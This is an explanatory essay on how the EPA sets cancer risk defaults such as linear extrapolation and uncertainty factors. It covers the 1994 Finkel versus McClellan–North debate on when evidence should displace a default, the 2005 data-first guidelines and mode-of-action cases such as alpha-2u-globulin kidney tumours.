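The line starts near the bottom of the observed range because the assessor's choice of curve matters least there. The usual models give similar doses for effects as small as 1% and diverge only below that. Starting from the top of the range could be badly misleading. In a laboratory study of rats exposed to formaldehyde, a straight line down from the results at 14.3 parts per million would have predicted 37 nasal tumours at 5.6 parts per million, but the laboratory found two, according to the National Academies.

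The simpler method, a straight line from the 10% dose, did not change the estimates much. Gold and colleagues found that it gives a similar dose to the multistage upper limit for a risk of one in 100,000. Their work also suggests that the exact tumour counts affect the final figure less than one might expect. Laboratories test a narrow range of doses, close to the highest the animals can tolerate, so the 10% dose cannot be very far from the top dose. Gaylor and Gold had earlier studied 139 carcinogens and found that dividing the top dose by seven was likely to come within a factor of ten of the point of departure. The straight line then lowers the dose by a factor of 100,000 to reach a risk of one in a million. Once a chemical has tested positive, an assessor could therefore make a rough estimate from its general toxicity before anyone had calculated a cancer potency.

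### Uncertainty factors

For effects other than cancer, such as liver damage, regulators traditionally assumed a threshold and used safety (or uncertainty) factors. Dividing the same point of departure by Fitzhugh and Lehman's factor of 100 gives an allowed dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram a day, which is 1,000 times the dose the straight line allows for a one-in-a-million risk. If the straight line is correct, people who receive that dose have an extra risk of one in a thousand.

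A factor of 100 may be too small here, because 10 mg already harms one animal in ten. Assessors could add another factor of ten for starting from a harmful dose, and up to another ten in case children are more sensitive, for a total of up to 10,000. Gold and colleagues report that in 1991 the EPA suggested using 3,000 instead, because all four uncertainties are unlikely to be at their worst together. The table shows how much the allowed dose depends on these choices for the same animal result.

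| Assumption | Allowed dose (mg/kg a day) | Extra risk if the straight line is right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, target of one in a million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Straight line, target of one in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Threshold, factor of 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Threshold, factor of 3,000 | 0.0033 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Threshold, factor of 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The factors of ten are defaults too, and assessors can replace all or part of one when they have better information. For example, the factor for differences between species covers both how much of the chemical reaches a tissue and how strongly the tissue reacts. If assessors use a model of how the body handles the chemical to estimate the first, they can keep a factor of about three, the square root of ten, for the second.

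Dividing by the factors gives the **reference dose**, a daily dose likely to cause no appreciable harm over a lifetime, even in sensitive people. Assessors then divide people's exposure by the reference dose. A result of two means that people receive twice the reference dose, but it doesn't mean that their risk is twice as high, or give any probability of harm. The EPA acknowledged that this is a problem for economists, who need to know how much illness a stricter limit would prevent. In its newer guidelines for effects other than cancer, the agency no longer assumes a true threshold, because experiments can't readily distinguish one from a curve that becomes very shallow at low doses.

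## How much evidence should it take to set a default aside?

In its 1986 guidelines, the EPA told assessors to use the linear model "in the absence of adequate information to the contrary", but it never defined "adequate". A company with evidence that its solvent had a threshold could not know in advance whether that evidence was strong enough. The decision matters because replacing the linear model with a threshold can raise the allowed dose a thousandfold.

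The National Academies committee that reviewed the EPA's methods in 1994 tried to infer the agency's standard from its past decisions. The EPA apparently departed from a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified it, and it relied on its Science Advisory Board to judge whether they did. It seemed to consider both the quality of the data and the strength of the theory behind the departure. But the agency had never published this standard as a rule, and the standard doesn't specify whether scientists must agree that the solvent could have a threshold, that it probably has one, or that a straight line is no longer credible.

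The committee worried that without stated criteria the EPA could make exceptions ad hoc, which would defeat the purpose of having defaults. Companies planning studies also needed to know what evidence to collect and when to submit it. But if the agency applied its criteria too strictly, the defaults would become fixed rules. The committee therefore recommended only that the EPA "consider attempting" to make its criteria more formal. It was firmer about procedure, telling the agency to label every default, give the scientific and policy reasons for it, and keep using outside experts to review departures in public. It recognised that this could add to the delays for which critics already blamed the EPA, and that the agency might struggle to hire scientists experienced enough to judge the evidence.

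Even when a default stayed in place, the committee wanted assessors to tell officials about any alternative model that might have equal or greater scientific support, and to explain how it would change the estimate. The EPA could then require strong evidence to replace a default but much less to mention an alternative.

### Why the committee recommended no rule

The committee listed six objectives for a rule on choosing and leaving defaults: protecting public health, ensuring scientific validity, avoiding serious errors in the estimates, encouraging research, keeping the process orderly and predictable, and earning public trust through openness. These objectives can conflict. An agency that puts public health first may accept risk estimates that are probably too high, and therefore less accurate. The most open procedure may not produce the most scientifically valid answer.

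After long discussion, members still disagreed about whether the EPA should lean towards caution or aim for the estimate most likely to be true, and about whether to recommend a rule at all. Many thought that weighing society's values was a job for people the public had chosen, directly or indirectly, and that a recommendation from scientists would suggest that science could settle the question. In 1990, Congress had also provided for a separate Risk Assessment and Management Commission, apparently to deal with such policy issues.

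Other members replied that this was one of the most important choices in risk assessment and that making it well required scientific expertise. They thought it was no more political than other matters the committee had advised on, and they pointed out that declining to recommend a rule was also a policy choice. They had a point, since the lack of a recommendation left the EPA with its unwritten practice. The committee instead published two opposing papers by three of its members as appendices.

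### Plausible conservatism

Adam Finkel wrote the first paper, National Academies Appendix N-1, on behalf of the members who favoured caution. He argued that because officials must act before they know the true risk, their estimates will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. When they overestimate a risk, society spends more on control than it would have chosen to if it had known the true risk, and when they underestimate one, more people die than society would have tolerated. Finkel took public attitudes and environmental law as evidence that people consider underestimating worse. He concluded that assessors should lean towards overstating risks, but only as far as credible science allows.

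Under Finkel's procedure, the EPA would first ask knowledgeable scientists which models they consider plausible as a general rule for each gap in knowledge, then adopt the most cautious of these as its default. Suppose they consider both a straight line and a threshold plausible for carcinogens. The straight line becomes the default because it gives the higher estimate of risk. Finkel excluded steeper curves because scientists found them plausible only for certain individual chemicals.

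The assessor would then use the default model to show the range of uncertainty in the result, and officials would choose a figure from that range according to how cautious they wanted to be. Finkel also wanted the EPA to check its estimates against observations. For example, if a chemical has caused no detectable excess of cancer in the people who work with it, its potency cannot be above a certain limit.

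To replace a default, the EPA would need "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists" that the alternative is now the cautious end of the plausible range. This test is hard to meet for anyone who wants a lower estimate. Even if most toxicologists believe the solvent has a threshold, the straight line remains the most cautious plausible model as long as they still consider it plausible, so the company has to persuade them that the straight line is no longer credible for this chemical. A critic who wants a higher estimate has an easier task, because scientists need only agree that the more cautious model is plausible. Finkel acknowledged this difference but expected the need for consensus to keep such cases rare.

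He chose the wording as a compromise between familiar legal standards. If the EPA required proof beyond reasonable doubt, a single dissenting scientist could block a change. If it required only that the evidence favour the alternative, the agency might abandon a default one year and return to it the next.

Finkel distinguished the level of conservatism, meaning how unlikely it is that an estimate is too low, from the amount, meaning how far the estimate lies above the middle of the range. Physicists know the speed of light so precisely that a very cautious upper limit might be only one mile per second above their best estimate of 186,300. He thought that as toxicologists learned more about a chemical, the EPA could likewise lower its estimates while keeping the same level of caution. It could then often relax its controls without making people any less sure of their safety.

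### Why lean towards overstatement?

Finkel extended the airport analogy to cover a choice between models. A traveller hears that her airline may have either one ticket agent and a 20-minute queue, or a dozen agents and no queue. If she allows ten minutes, the average, she will miss her plane whenever the queue is long. Finkel thought she would allow the full 20 minutes as long as the long queue was plausible. The analogy is persuasive partly because allowing 20 minutes is such a small inconvenience. If catching the plane meant giving up a day's pay, she would want to know how likely the long queue was, but under Finkel's test that probability doesn't matter once the cautious model is considered plausible.

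Finkel also believed that, over the previous decade or so, scientists had put much more effort into theories that would lower risk estimates, such as thresholds, than into theories that would raise them, such as chemicals being more harmful in combination. He did not consider this improper, and he wanted the EPA to take advantage of it by starting with high estimates. A company that would profit from a lower estimate then has a reason to pay for the research, whereas few people have a comparable financial reason to find out whether a middling estimate is too low. This reasoning is sensible, but Finkel gave no figures for research spending, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

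Some critics thought a standard other than "the best science" was disrespectful to scientists. Finkel answered that a new theory that has persuaded most specialists is more likely to last than one with a few enthusiastic supporters. Scientists would have to persuade their colleagues first, but their work would then be harder for the next new theory to displace.

He also denied that the "best science" approach avoids value judgements. Suppose a laboratory tests four groups of animals, the males and females of two species. The EPA would base its estimate on the most sensitive group, while critics would pool all four because that uses more data. But if people resemble the most sensitive group, including the other three makes the estimate worse. When an assessor doesn't know which group people resemble, choosing a method means choosing which mistake to risk. Choosing a "best estimate" involves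 the same kind of judgement, since the most likely value, the median and the mean can be far apart.

### The case against caution as the test

Roger McClellan and Warner North, two other committee members, replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted that the EPA should choose defaults that are both plausible and cautious, and thought it already did. They objected to using caution to decide whether to set a default aside when evidence about a particular chemical became available.

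McClellan and North thought Finkel's test was too strict. Scientists can rarely show that a model is implausible at doses far below those they can study. The solvent's maker might spend years on a detailed model of how the chemical acts in the liver, and toxicologists might still consider a straight line plausible. McClellan and North argued that the detailed model could be more useful anyway, because it uses more information about the chemical. They pointed to formaldehyde, for which measurements in animal tissue had reduced the upper estimate of risk about fiftyfold.

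If companies expected to fail the test, they would stop paying for research, and estimates would continue to rest on defaults. McClellan and North thought that a decade or more of well-chosen research might save billions of dollars in control costs and protect people better. In *Risk assessment*, McClellan (2003) again urged scientists to direct research at the main uncertainties, so that assessors could replace defaults with specific evidence. This argument is partly compatible with Finkel's argument about research incentives. A high estimate gives companies a reason to do research, but only if they have a realistic chance of changing it. Neither appendix contains evidence of how strict the test can be before companies stop paying for research.

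McClellan and North also thought that Finkel's test would take decisions away from risk managers. As Latin had argued, whoever picks a single estimate may already have settled the policy. McClellan and North accepted single numbers for quickly screening chemicals, but for important decisions they wanted assessors to present the results of several plausible models. An official could then override a cautious default if she called this a policy decision and took responsibility for it. They wanted the EPA to set its general degree of caution by rulemaking, with public comment.

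A good adviser would tell a traveller going to the airport that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of taking more than an hour is below 5%. This is more helpful than a single inflated number. The odds can be estimated because taxi drivers make the journey every day and can count the delays. Nobody can count how often thresholds exist at doses too low to study, so assessors would have to ask scientists for their personal judgement of the odds. The National Academies committee called this method difficult and "essentially untried" in regulation.

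Finkel replied that McClellan and North had misread him. Like them, he wanted assessors to report a range of results, but he wanted the range calculated from the default model. He accepted that officials might decide against reducing a risk because of the cost, or because they lacked confidence in the science. He objected only to declaring, as a matter of science, that a risk was already acceptable because a less worrying model existed. He also asked why caution should be a good reason to choose a default but not to keep it.

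An agency chooses a default before it has evidence about a particular chemical, so arguably the default should give way when that evidence arrives. But new evidence rarely removes all doubt, and somebody still has to decide how to treat what remains. Finkel wanted to settle that in advance with a rule, whereas McClellan and North would leave more of it to the official handling the case. Their approach respects the official's authority, but it also lets her pick whichever estimate suits the decision she already prefers, which is what the 1983 committee hoped to prevent.

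McClellan and North did not say how much evidence would be enough either. They agreed that the EPA needed better criteria, but thought that scientific judgement would always be central to the decision and that the existing process worked reasonably well. They criticised Finkel for relying on the vague word "plausible", but under their own approach assessors would also have to decide which models were plausible enough to report. In another report, the National Academies saw clear advantages in giving several estimates, but warned that the results may not be credible if assessors choose their methods case by case without guidance.

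### When two models are equally plausible

Suppose people near a factory take in enough solvent to give them a lifetime cancer risk of one in a thousand if risk rises in a straight line with dose, and no risk if there is a threshold. Toxicologists are evenly divided between the two, so the average risk is one in 2,000. The whole 1994 committee agreed that an assessor should not report only that average.

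Under Finkel's rule, the assessor keeps the straight line and estimates the risk at one in a thousand. McClellan and North would tell the official that the risk has a 50% chance of being at or near zero and a 50% chance of being one in a thousand. This describes the state of knowledge better. But if the law requires action on risks above one in 10,000, the official still needs a rule for deciding whether the solvent is over the limit, and Finkel's approach provides one.

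If 10,000 people live near the factory, the straight line implies ten extra cancers over their lifetimes, so if the straight line and a threshold were equally likely, many officials would probably require controls under either approach. The choice of rule matters more when the evidence strongly favours one model. If the odds were nine to one in favour of a threshold, the straight line might still be plausible, and Finkel's default would then stay. He did not say how improbable a model must become before scientists should stop calling it plausible.

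Suppose 100 chemicals have these odds, and 10,000 people live near each one. If the EPA keeps the default for all 100, it will impose controls on about 90 of them for no benefit. If it drops the default for all 100, the other ten or so will cause around 100 cancers. Toxicologists cannot say which result is worse, because that depends on what the controls cost and how much society will pay to prevent a cancer.

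An agency can also respond to such odds without changing its risk estimate. When the EPA considered a figure between those implied by two rival theories of dioxin's potency, Finkel thought it should have kept its estimate and, if it wished, relaxed the limit on the grounds that the estimate was probably too high. McClellan and North also wanted officials to present such decisions as policy, so the two sides were closer on this point than their papers suggest.

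### Two other rules

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) proposed that the EPA replace a default when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. Finkel was on that committee too, but this test compares only how plausible the models are, not how cautious. If toxicologists are evenly divided about the solvent, the default stays, as it does under Finkel's rule. If they favor a threshold nine to one, it would probably replace the straight line, even though the line is still plausible. "Clearly" doesn't specify the odds either, but under this test a company has to show that its model is much better supported than the default, not that the default is untenable. *Science and Decisions* also covers calculating risks under several models, as McClellan and North had wanted.

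*Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, explains why some defaults may need more protection than others. Senior officials leave routine risk decisions to their staff, who may unwittingly decide differently than the officials would have. Defaults adopted for policy reasons help prevent this. The paper concludes that these defaults must be "hard", so a departure should require strong evidence and an assurance that the alternative will still serve the policy. An assumption that an agency adopted only as its best scientific guess has no such purpose, so the agency could reasonably replace it whenever it found a better one.

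The EPA's later body-weight conversion for animal doses, which it considered unbiased, is close to a purely scientific default. Good data on how rats and people process the solvent could replace it fairly easily. The EPA chose the straight line partly to protect health, so anyone replacing it would also have to show that people would still be protected. But most defaults combine science and policy, as the straight line does. Companies would have an incentive to argue that a default is purely scientific, and their opponents to argue that it is policy.

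| Rule | What it takes to leave the default | Who judges | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible conservatism (Finkel) | General agreement that the default is no longer plausible, or that a more cautious model is | Scientists, through expert review | Keeping a default that overstates the risk |
| Several plausible models (McClellan and North) | No fixed test; assessors report a plausible alternative alongside the default | Scientists judge plausibility, and officials decide how to act on it | Choosing the estimate that suits the decision |
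| Clearly superior alternative (2009 committee) | Evidence that the alternative is clearly more plausible | The EPA | Dropping a cautious default that was right |
| Separate policy and science defaults | For policy defaults, strong evidence and assurance that the policy is still met; for scientific ones, a better-supported assumption | Officials on policy, scientists on evidence | Putting a default in the wrong category |

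The 2009 rule has a practical advantage when experiments cannot test the relevant doses. Nobody may ever be able to rule out a straight-line dose response for the solvent at a risk of one in a million, so under Finkel's rule the default could become permanent even if the evidence against it kept growing. But under the 2009 rule, the EPA would sometimes drop a cautious assumption that still had a real chance of being correct. Officials can limit this drawback if assessors keep reporting the old default's estimate beside the new one, especially where a mistake would affect many people.

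All four rules depend on words such as "plausible", "clearly" and "strong", which reviewers can interpret differently. The National Academies committee doubted that any verbal formula could capture these judgements without inviting misinterpretation. An agency could make its formula more precise by publishing its reasons whenever it accepts or refuses a departure from the default, so that the next company can see what kind of evidence it has accepted.

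## How did the EPA move from defaults first to data first?

The EPA's 1986 guidelines started from the default. An assessor extended the dose-response curve in a straight line down to zero dose "in the absence of adequate information to the contrary", and anyone who wanted a different curve had to supply that information. Under the 2005 guidelines, an assessor studies all the evidence on the chemical first and uses a default only where the evidence leaves a gap. An assessor who starts with the data still has to decide whether they are good enough to do without the default, so the EPA was wrong to argue that this reversal made it unnecessary to say how much evidence should displace one.

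### A working rule in 1996

According to the EPA's *Proposed Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1996), assessors working under the 1986 guidelines used defaults routinely and, until recently, departed from them only occasionally. Some observers thought the agency resisted departures too strongly, while others questioned whether proposed departures had enough support. The science had also advanced. In 1986 the agency had called the mechanisms of cancer "largely unknown", but it wrote "This is no longer true" in a working paper that the 1994 committee reprinted.

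The 1996 proposal was partly a reply to the 1994 committee. Before the EPA could set certain air pollution standards, Congress required it to publish revised cancer guidelines or explain why it would not follow the committee's recommendations.

Under the proposal, an assessor uses the default "without pause" if nobody has studied how the hypothetical solvent causes tumours. She also uses it if the existing studies are inadequate. If the evidence supports a threshold and a straight line equally well, she calculates the risk both ways and reports both results to the official. If the evidence makes the threshold "the more reasonable judgment", she uses the threshold.

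Although the EPA declined to adopt either side's criteria from the 1994 dispute, this rule was closer to McClellan and North's position than to Finkel's. Reviewers had to generally accept the alternative as the most reasonable judgement, but they did not have to agree that the default was no longer plausible. The agency did not require an argument for leaving a default to remove all reasonable doubt, but it did look for a scientific principle that specialists generally accepted and experiments testing whether that principle applied to the chemical in question.

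The EPA refused to turn this into a checklist because it thought that no single checklist would suit both quick screening assessments and full ones, and that a checklist would encourage rote discussion. In a screening assessment, staff may deliberately assume the worst so that they can drop a chemical from further study if its risk still looks low. In a full assessment, they should replace those assumptions with data. This difference is a good argument for treating screening separately, but it doesn't show that full assessments can't share a standard.

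Kreeger reports in *New EPA Cancer Risk Guidelines Receiving Favorable Reactions* that researchers and industry representatives welcomed the proposal, while environmental and consumer groups warned about how people might interpret parts of it. The EPA expected little change for chemicals that nobody had studied in new ways.

### The reversal of 2003 and 2005

The EPA took nine more years to finish the guidelines. A July 1999 draft became interim guidance in November 2001. The EPA told assessors using it to apply "the best science and risk assessment techniques available" at the time, an instruction that doesn't specify when to use a default. Some assessments in the agency's IRIS database used the 1996 and 1999 drafts. TERA describes the quantitative methods in both drafts as comparable to those in the final 2005 guidelines, which means much of the change in calculation reached practice before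 2005.

The EPA first put data before defaults in its *Draft Final Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2003). Earlier versions had started from defaults, though new evidence might justify departing from them. The 2003 draft instead took "a critical analysis of the available information as the starting point". The final text, in the EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), kept this wording almost unchanged. After this analysis, assessors could use a default "if needed to address uncertainty or the absence of critical information".

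The EPA's *Questions and Answers* (2005) lists this change as a "clarification" of the 1999 text. In its response to public comments, however, the EPA called it a "change in position" and said that its earlier position was often to use a default unless there was sufficient reason not to.

The 2003 and 2005 texts repeat most of the 1996 rule, including the instruction to report both models when the evidence fits both, but the corresponding passages omit the sentence directing assessors to use the data when they support the more reasonable judgement. The table compares the three approaches for the solvent.

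| Evidence about the solvent | 1986 guidelines | 1996 proposal | 2005 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study of how it causes tumours | Straight line | Straight line | Straight line |
| A study with serious flaws | Straight line | Straight line | Straight line |
| Good studies that fit a threshold and a straight line equally well | Straight line | Both | Both, with the straight line as a benchmark |
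| Good studies that favour a threshold | Depends on whether the evidence is "adequate" | Threshold, if it is "the more reasonable judgment" | Depends on whether the evidence on how the solvent acts is "sufficient" |

### Did the EPA still need criteria for departures?

Commenters on the drafts had asked for specific criteria for departing from defaults. The EPA replied that its change in position "obviates a direct response", seemingly because assessors who no longer start from a default don't need criteria for departing from one.

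Suppose the solvent's maker submits a study suggesting that the tumours develop only after the solvent injures the liver, and that small doses do not injure it. In 1986 the assessor would have asked whether the study was good enough to replace the straight line, and in 2005 she would have asked whether it was good enough to avoid using the line in the first place. If the study fell short, she would have drawn the same line in both years. Putting data first did not answer the request, because she and the company still needed to know how good the study had to be.

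The reversal changes what the assessor has to explain. Before using the straight-line default, she must analyse the study and describe what is missing from it, which gives the company something to correct. An assessor who began with the default could more easily have left the study aside. Reporting both models when the evidence is balanced is a larger change, but the agency had already proposed that in 1996 and could have adopted it without reversing the order.

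In both 2003 and 2005 the EPA also wrote that it was "neither possible nor desirable" to specify step-by-step criteria for invoking a default, given the variety of data, assessments and decisions. This is a better argument, since nobody can foresee every combination of studies. But the 1994 committee had suggested only a more formal standard, not step-by-step criteria, and the EPA had stated a general standard in one sentence in 1996.

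The agency was stricter about which curve assessors fit to tumour counts, a less important choice. Many curves fit the counts reasonably well, but their estimates can differ several-fold at the lower end of the observed doses. So the EPA has one standard procedure, and an assessor who uses another must justify it and compare the results. In the 2003 draft, the EPA explained that without a preferred model it would be hard to assure people that nobody had picked the one that "gave the most desired result". The same concern applies to the choice between a straight line and a threshold, which can change the allowed dose a thousandfold.

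Peer reviewers decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The 2005 guidelines tell the agency to ask its Science Advisory Board or another independent panel whether experts have reached a consensus. The 1994 committee had found a similar unwritten practice. Some commenters complained that the agency's guidance on judging evidence had raised the standard for leaving the linear default to a level "impossible or very difficult to achieve". The EPA answered that it could not reasonably speculate about all possible data sets, without confirming or denying that the standard had risen.

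### From letters to descriptions

The same revisions changed how assessors report whether a chemical causes cancer. Under the 1986 guidelines, they first placed the chemical in a group from A to E, based mainly on tumours in people and animals, and then used other evidence to adjust the result. Since 2005 they have used a **weight-of-evidence** approach, judging the quality and consistency of all relevant studies together in one step. They explain the conclusion in a short narrative that names the important defaults, and they attach one of five standard descriptors: carcinogenic to humans, likely to be carcinogenic, suggestive evidence of carcinogenicity, too little information to judge, or not likely to be carcinogenic to humans.

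The solvent was probably in Group C under the old system and would probably now have the "suggestive" descriptor. In the narrative, an assessor can also state conditions that a letter cannot convey. A chemical may be likely to cause cancer when people inhale it but not when they swallow it, and an assessor can use a different descriptor for each. In 1996 the EPA considered adding letters and numbers to cover such differences, but estimated that it would need 10 to 30 codes, too many for people to remember.

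The 1996 proposal had only three descriptors: "known/likely", "cannot be determined" and "not likely". Many commenters found these too broad, and the EPA separated "known" from "likely" and made "suggestive" a descriptor of its own. Commenters also asked it to define words such as "convincing", "compelling" and "suggestive". In the final guidelines, the EPA gives examples of evidence that could lead to each descriptor and tells officials to read the whole narrative. But an official in a hurry will probably look at the descriptor first, and two assessors could still disagree about whether the same test results are "suggestive" or show a "likely" hazard.

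### A straight line or a reference dose

An assessor's view of how a chemical causes cancer also determines how she extrapolates to low doses. She uses a straight line if the evidence indicates that the dose-response curve is straight at low doses, as the EPA expects for chemicals that cause mutations. She also uses a straight line by default if she has too little evidence about how the chemical works. She can use a nonlinear method if a rigorous analysis supports it, and may present results from both methods if both have significant biological support and scientists have not reached a consensus.

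The EPA calls a dose-response curve "nonlinear" if it is flat at zero dose, so that the first tiny amount adds almost no risk. The curve doesn't need a threshold, so a risk that rises with the square of the dose meets this definition even though no dose is entirely harmless. If 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day causes tumours in 10% of animals, the risk on such a curve at a dose 1,000 times lower is about one in 10 million. On a straight line, it would be one in 10,000. The company therefore does not have to prove that a harmless dose exists.

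In 1996 the EPA proposed that assessors handle nonlinear cases by reporting the **margin of exposure**, which is the point of departure divided by the dose people receive. With a point of departure of 10 mg and an exposure of 0.01 mg, the margin is 1,000. An official would decide whether that was enough, considering, for example, how steeply the curve fell, how serious the effect was and how much people differed in sensitivity. The 2005 guidelines instead recommend a reference dose, as for effects other than cancer. This moves more of the judgement back into the assessment, because assessors choose the uncertainty factor. In this example, people receive a tenth of the reference dose if the factor is 100, but three times the reference dose if it is 3,000.

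The EPA also said in 1996 that it was replacing the linearized multistage procedure with a straight line because the older procedure suggested more knowledge and sophistication than a default warranted. For the point of departure, the 2003 draft guidelines preferred the lower limit, partly because the agency wanted methods unlikely to underestimate risk. The final 2005 guidelines told assessors to present the central estimate as well, where practicable, so that officials could see how much caution the lower limit added.

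### Better use of science, or longer assessments?

The case for starting with the data is that the EPA should not ignore relevant studies just because it already has a default assumption. The EPA thought its new approach made the best use of data while keeping protective defaults for cases without any. The approach also gives companies and universities more reason to do research, since they can expect assessors to read it.

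The argument against starting with the data is that it makes the burden of proof less clear. Under the 1986 wording, the company knew it had to produce evidence, even if it did not know how much. Under the 2005 wording, an assessor has to explain why she needs a default, but the EPA still uses the straight line when evidence is insufficient. A company and an environmental group could each reasonably think the other has to prove its case. Starting with the data could also take longer, because the assessor must analyse each new study, and a company that benefits from delay has a reason to keep submitting them.

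Assessments became slow. In the 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, the National Research Council noted that many were taking 10 to 20 years, citing Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant, since the 1980s. In 2006 the Council urged the agency to finish the assessment using the data it had, but the EPA did not expect to finish until 2010. It had begun its formaldehyde assessment in 1997 and also expected to complete it in 2010.

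Both assessments began well before 2005, so the reversal cannot explain most of the delay. The National Research Council also blamed scientific controversy, regulatory requirements, political priorities and economic factors. Other federal agencies, including some that might have to pay for cleaning up the chemicals under review, had gained a more formal role in the process. But the Council identified disputes over choosing and replacing defaults as a cause of "sometimes great delays", and it listed the lack of fully specified criteria, which the EPA had declined to write four years earlier, as a possible obstacle to risk assessment.

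Meanwhile, the EPA's air office still had to set emission limits for plywood and composite wood plants, so it used an alternative to the outdated cancer estimate for formaldehyde. Defaults have an advantage here because they let the agency publish an estimate quickly and revise it later. Assessors who start with the data could do the same if the agency set a date after which new studies had to wait for the next revision.

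### The 2025 executive order and IRIS

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", that applies to all federal agencies. Under the order, their staff must document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model, be open about how likely their assumptions are, and weigh the scientific evidence as a whole. Staff should rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the decision.

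The order does not necessarily rule out the EPA's defaults. A cautious assumption can also be plausible, and the agency has long argued that the straight line has support in biology. But assessors would struggle to state how likely the line is to hold for a particular chemical, since nobody can observe the risks at very low doses. The order does not set a probability below which an assumption becomes "highly unlikely", so, like the 2005 guidelines, it leaves the decisive judgement to whoever applies it. It also puts a senior appointee chosen by the agency's head in charge of alleged violations, which gives political leaders a way to influence the assumptions assessors use. The 1983 committee had wanted to prevent such influence in individual cases.

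The future of IRIS became uncertain in 2025. Members of Congress introduced bills to stop the EPA from using IRIS assessments in its regulations, and in July the agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which ran the programme. The 2005 cancer guidelines were still in force at the time. If separate EPA offices take over the assessments, they will depend more on common guidelines to treat the same evidence consistently.

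## When has knowledge of mechanism displaced a default?

Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines, an assessor who wants to depart from the straight-line default needs to know the chemical's **mode of action**, the sequence of measurable biological steps from exposure to tumour. Toxicologists have spent decades studying these sequences, often because a valuable product was at stake. They have persuaded the EPA to ignore certain tumours and to measure some doses differently. The straight line has been harder to displace. The EPA accepted a threshold for chloroform, in a case that ended in court, but the longest dispute, over formaldehyde, was still open in the autumn of 2026.

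### Testing a proposed mode of action

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical solvent believes that the rats' liver tumours eventually developed as a result of liver injury. It first has to propose **key events**, which are measurable steps that the tumours depend on. In its account, liver enzymes turn the solvent into a reactive product that kills liver cells. The surviving cells then divide faster to replace the dead ones, which gives chance mutations more opportunities to multiply into a tumour.

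The EPA's assessors check the proposal against considerations adapted from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's 1965 list for judging whether one thing causes another. They look at how strong and consistent the link is. Injury and tumours should occur in the same organ, and different laboratories should find the same pattern. An experiment that interrupts the sequence is especially persuasive. If blocking the enzyme prevents both the injury and the tumours, the injury probably helps cause the tumours.

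The injury must also occur at the doses that cause tumours. If the five rats that developed tumours at the half dose showed no other sign of liver damage, injury could not explain their tumours. For the same reason, cells should die and divide before tumours appear. The sequence should also be plausible given what biologists know about how cancers develop.

Finally, the assessors consider other modes of action, and a proposal that passes every other test can still fail this one. If the solvent also damages DNA, injury might cause nearly all the tumours at the doses given to rats, while DNA damage causes a few at doses too low to cause injury. Injury would then explain the experiment well but be a poor guide to the risk for people living near the factory.

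The International Programme on Chemical Safety, a joint programme of the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other United Nations agencies, published a method for extending this analysis from rats to people. In *IPCS Framework for Analyzing the Relevance of a Cancer Mode of Action for Humans* (2006), Boobis and colleagues first ask whether there is enough evidence to establish the mode of action in animals. If there is, they ask whether it can reasonably be ruled out in people because of a fundamental, qualitative difference between the species, such as people lacking the enzyme involved. If it can't, they ask whether a quantitative difference rules it out. For example, people might have the enzyme but make so little of the reactive product that their liver cells would not die at any realistic exposure.

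According to a flow chart in the EPA guidelines, an assessor stops analysing the tumours if their mode of action is established in animals but irrelevant to people. Otherwise she extrapolates to low doses, with a straight line unless the mode of action supports a curve. The solvent's maker could still obtain a much higher allowed dose even if it failed to show that the rat tumours are irrelevant to people, because this kind of injury plausibly has a threshold.

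### Kidney tumours that only male rats develop

The EPA made its clearest departure from its defaults in 1991, before either framework existed. Several chemicals, including unleaded gasoline and d-limonene, a substance in citrus oils, caused kidney tumours in male rats, usually in no more than a quarter of the animals. Female rats and other species did not develop these tumours. Under the defaults, the tumours would still count as evidence that the chemicals could cause cancer in humans.

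The livers of male rats make a protein called alpha-2u-globulin, which the kidneys remove from the blood. According to the National Academies, studies suggested that certain chemicals or their breakdown products attach to this protein. The combination builds up in kidney cells as visible droplets, the cells die, and the tissue grows to replace them. Female rats have much less of the protein, and nobody had detected it in people.

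The EPA also considered whether the chemicals might cause tumours by damaging DNA. Short-term tests for genetic damage were generally negative, and none of the chemicals was known to react with DNA. Established kidney carcinogens behave differently. Dimethylnitrosamine, for example, produces many kidney tumours in both sexes after short exposure. Dietrich and Swenberg tested the proposed sequence in *The Presence of α2u-Globulin Is Necessary for d-Limonene Promotion of Male Rat Kidney Tumors* (1991). They found that d-limonene promoted kidney tumours in ordinary male rats but not in males of a strain that lacks α2u-globulin.

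The agency did not exempt a list of chemicals. It wrote criteria, and a chemical has to meet all of them:

- Treated male rats have more and larger droplets in the cells of their kidney tubules.
- The protein that accumulates in the droplets is alpha-2u-globulin.
- The kidneys show other damage typical of the disease, such as dying cells, debris blocking the tubules and mineral deposits.

If a chemical meets the criteria, and the protein alone accounts for the tumours, assessors disregard the tumours when deciding whether the chemical is a hazard and when calculating a dose. They also disregard the associated kidney disease. But if the same chemical caused liver tumours in mice, those would still count. The EPA's Science Advisory Board endorsed the policy after a public meeting, and most specialists supported it.

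Ronald Melnick, a toxicologist, disagreed in 1992. He suggested that alpha-2u-globulin might only carry the chemicals to the kidney, where they release toxic products. Those products would then do the damage, and the droplets would merely show that the protein was carrying the chemicals. People lack this protein, but they have others that might carry the same chemicals and harm the kidney without forming droplets.

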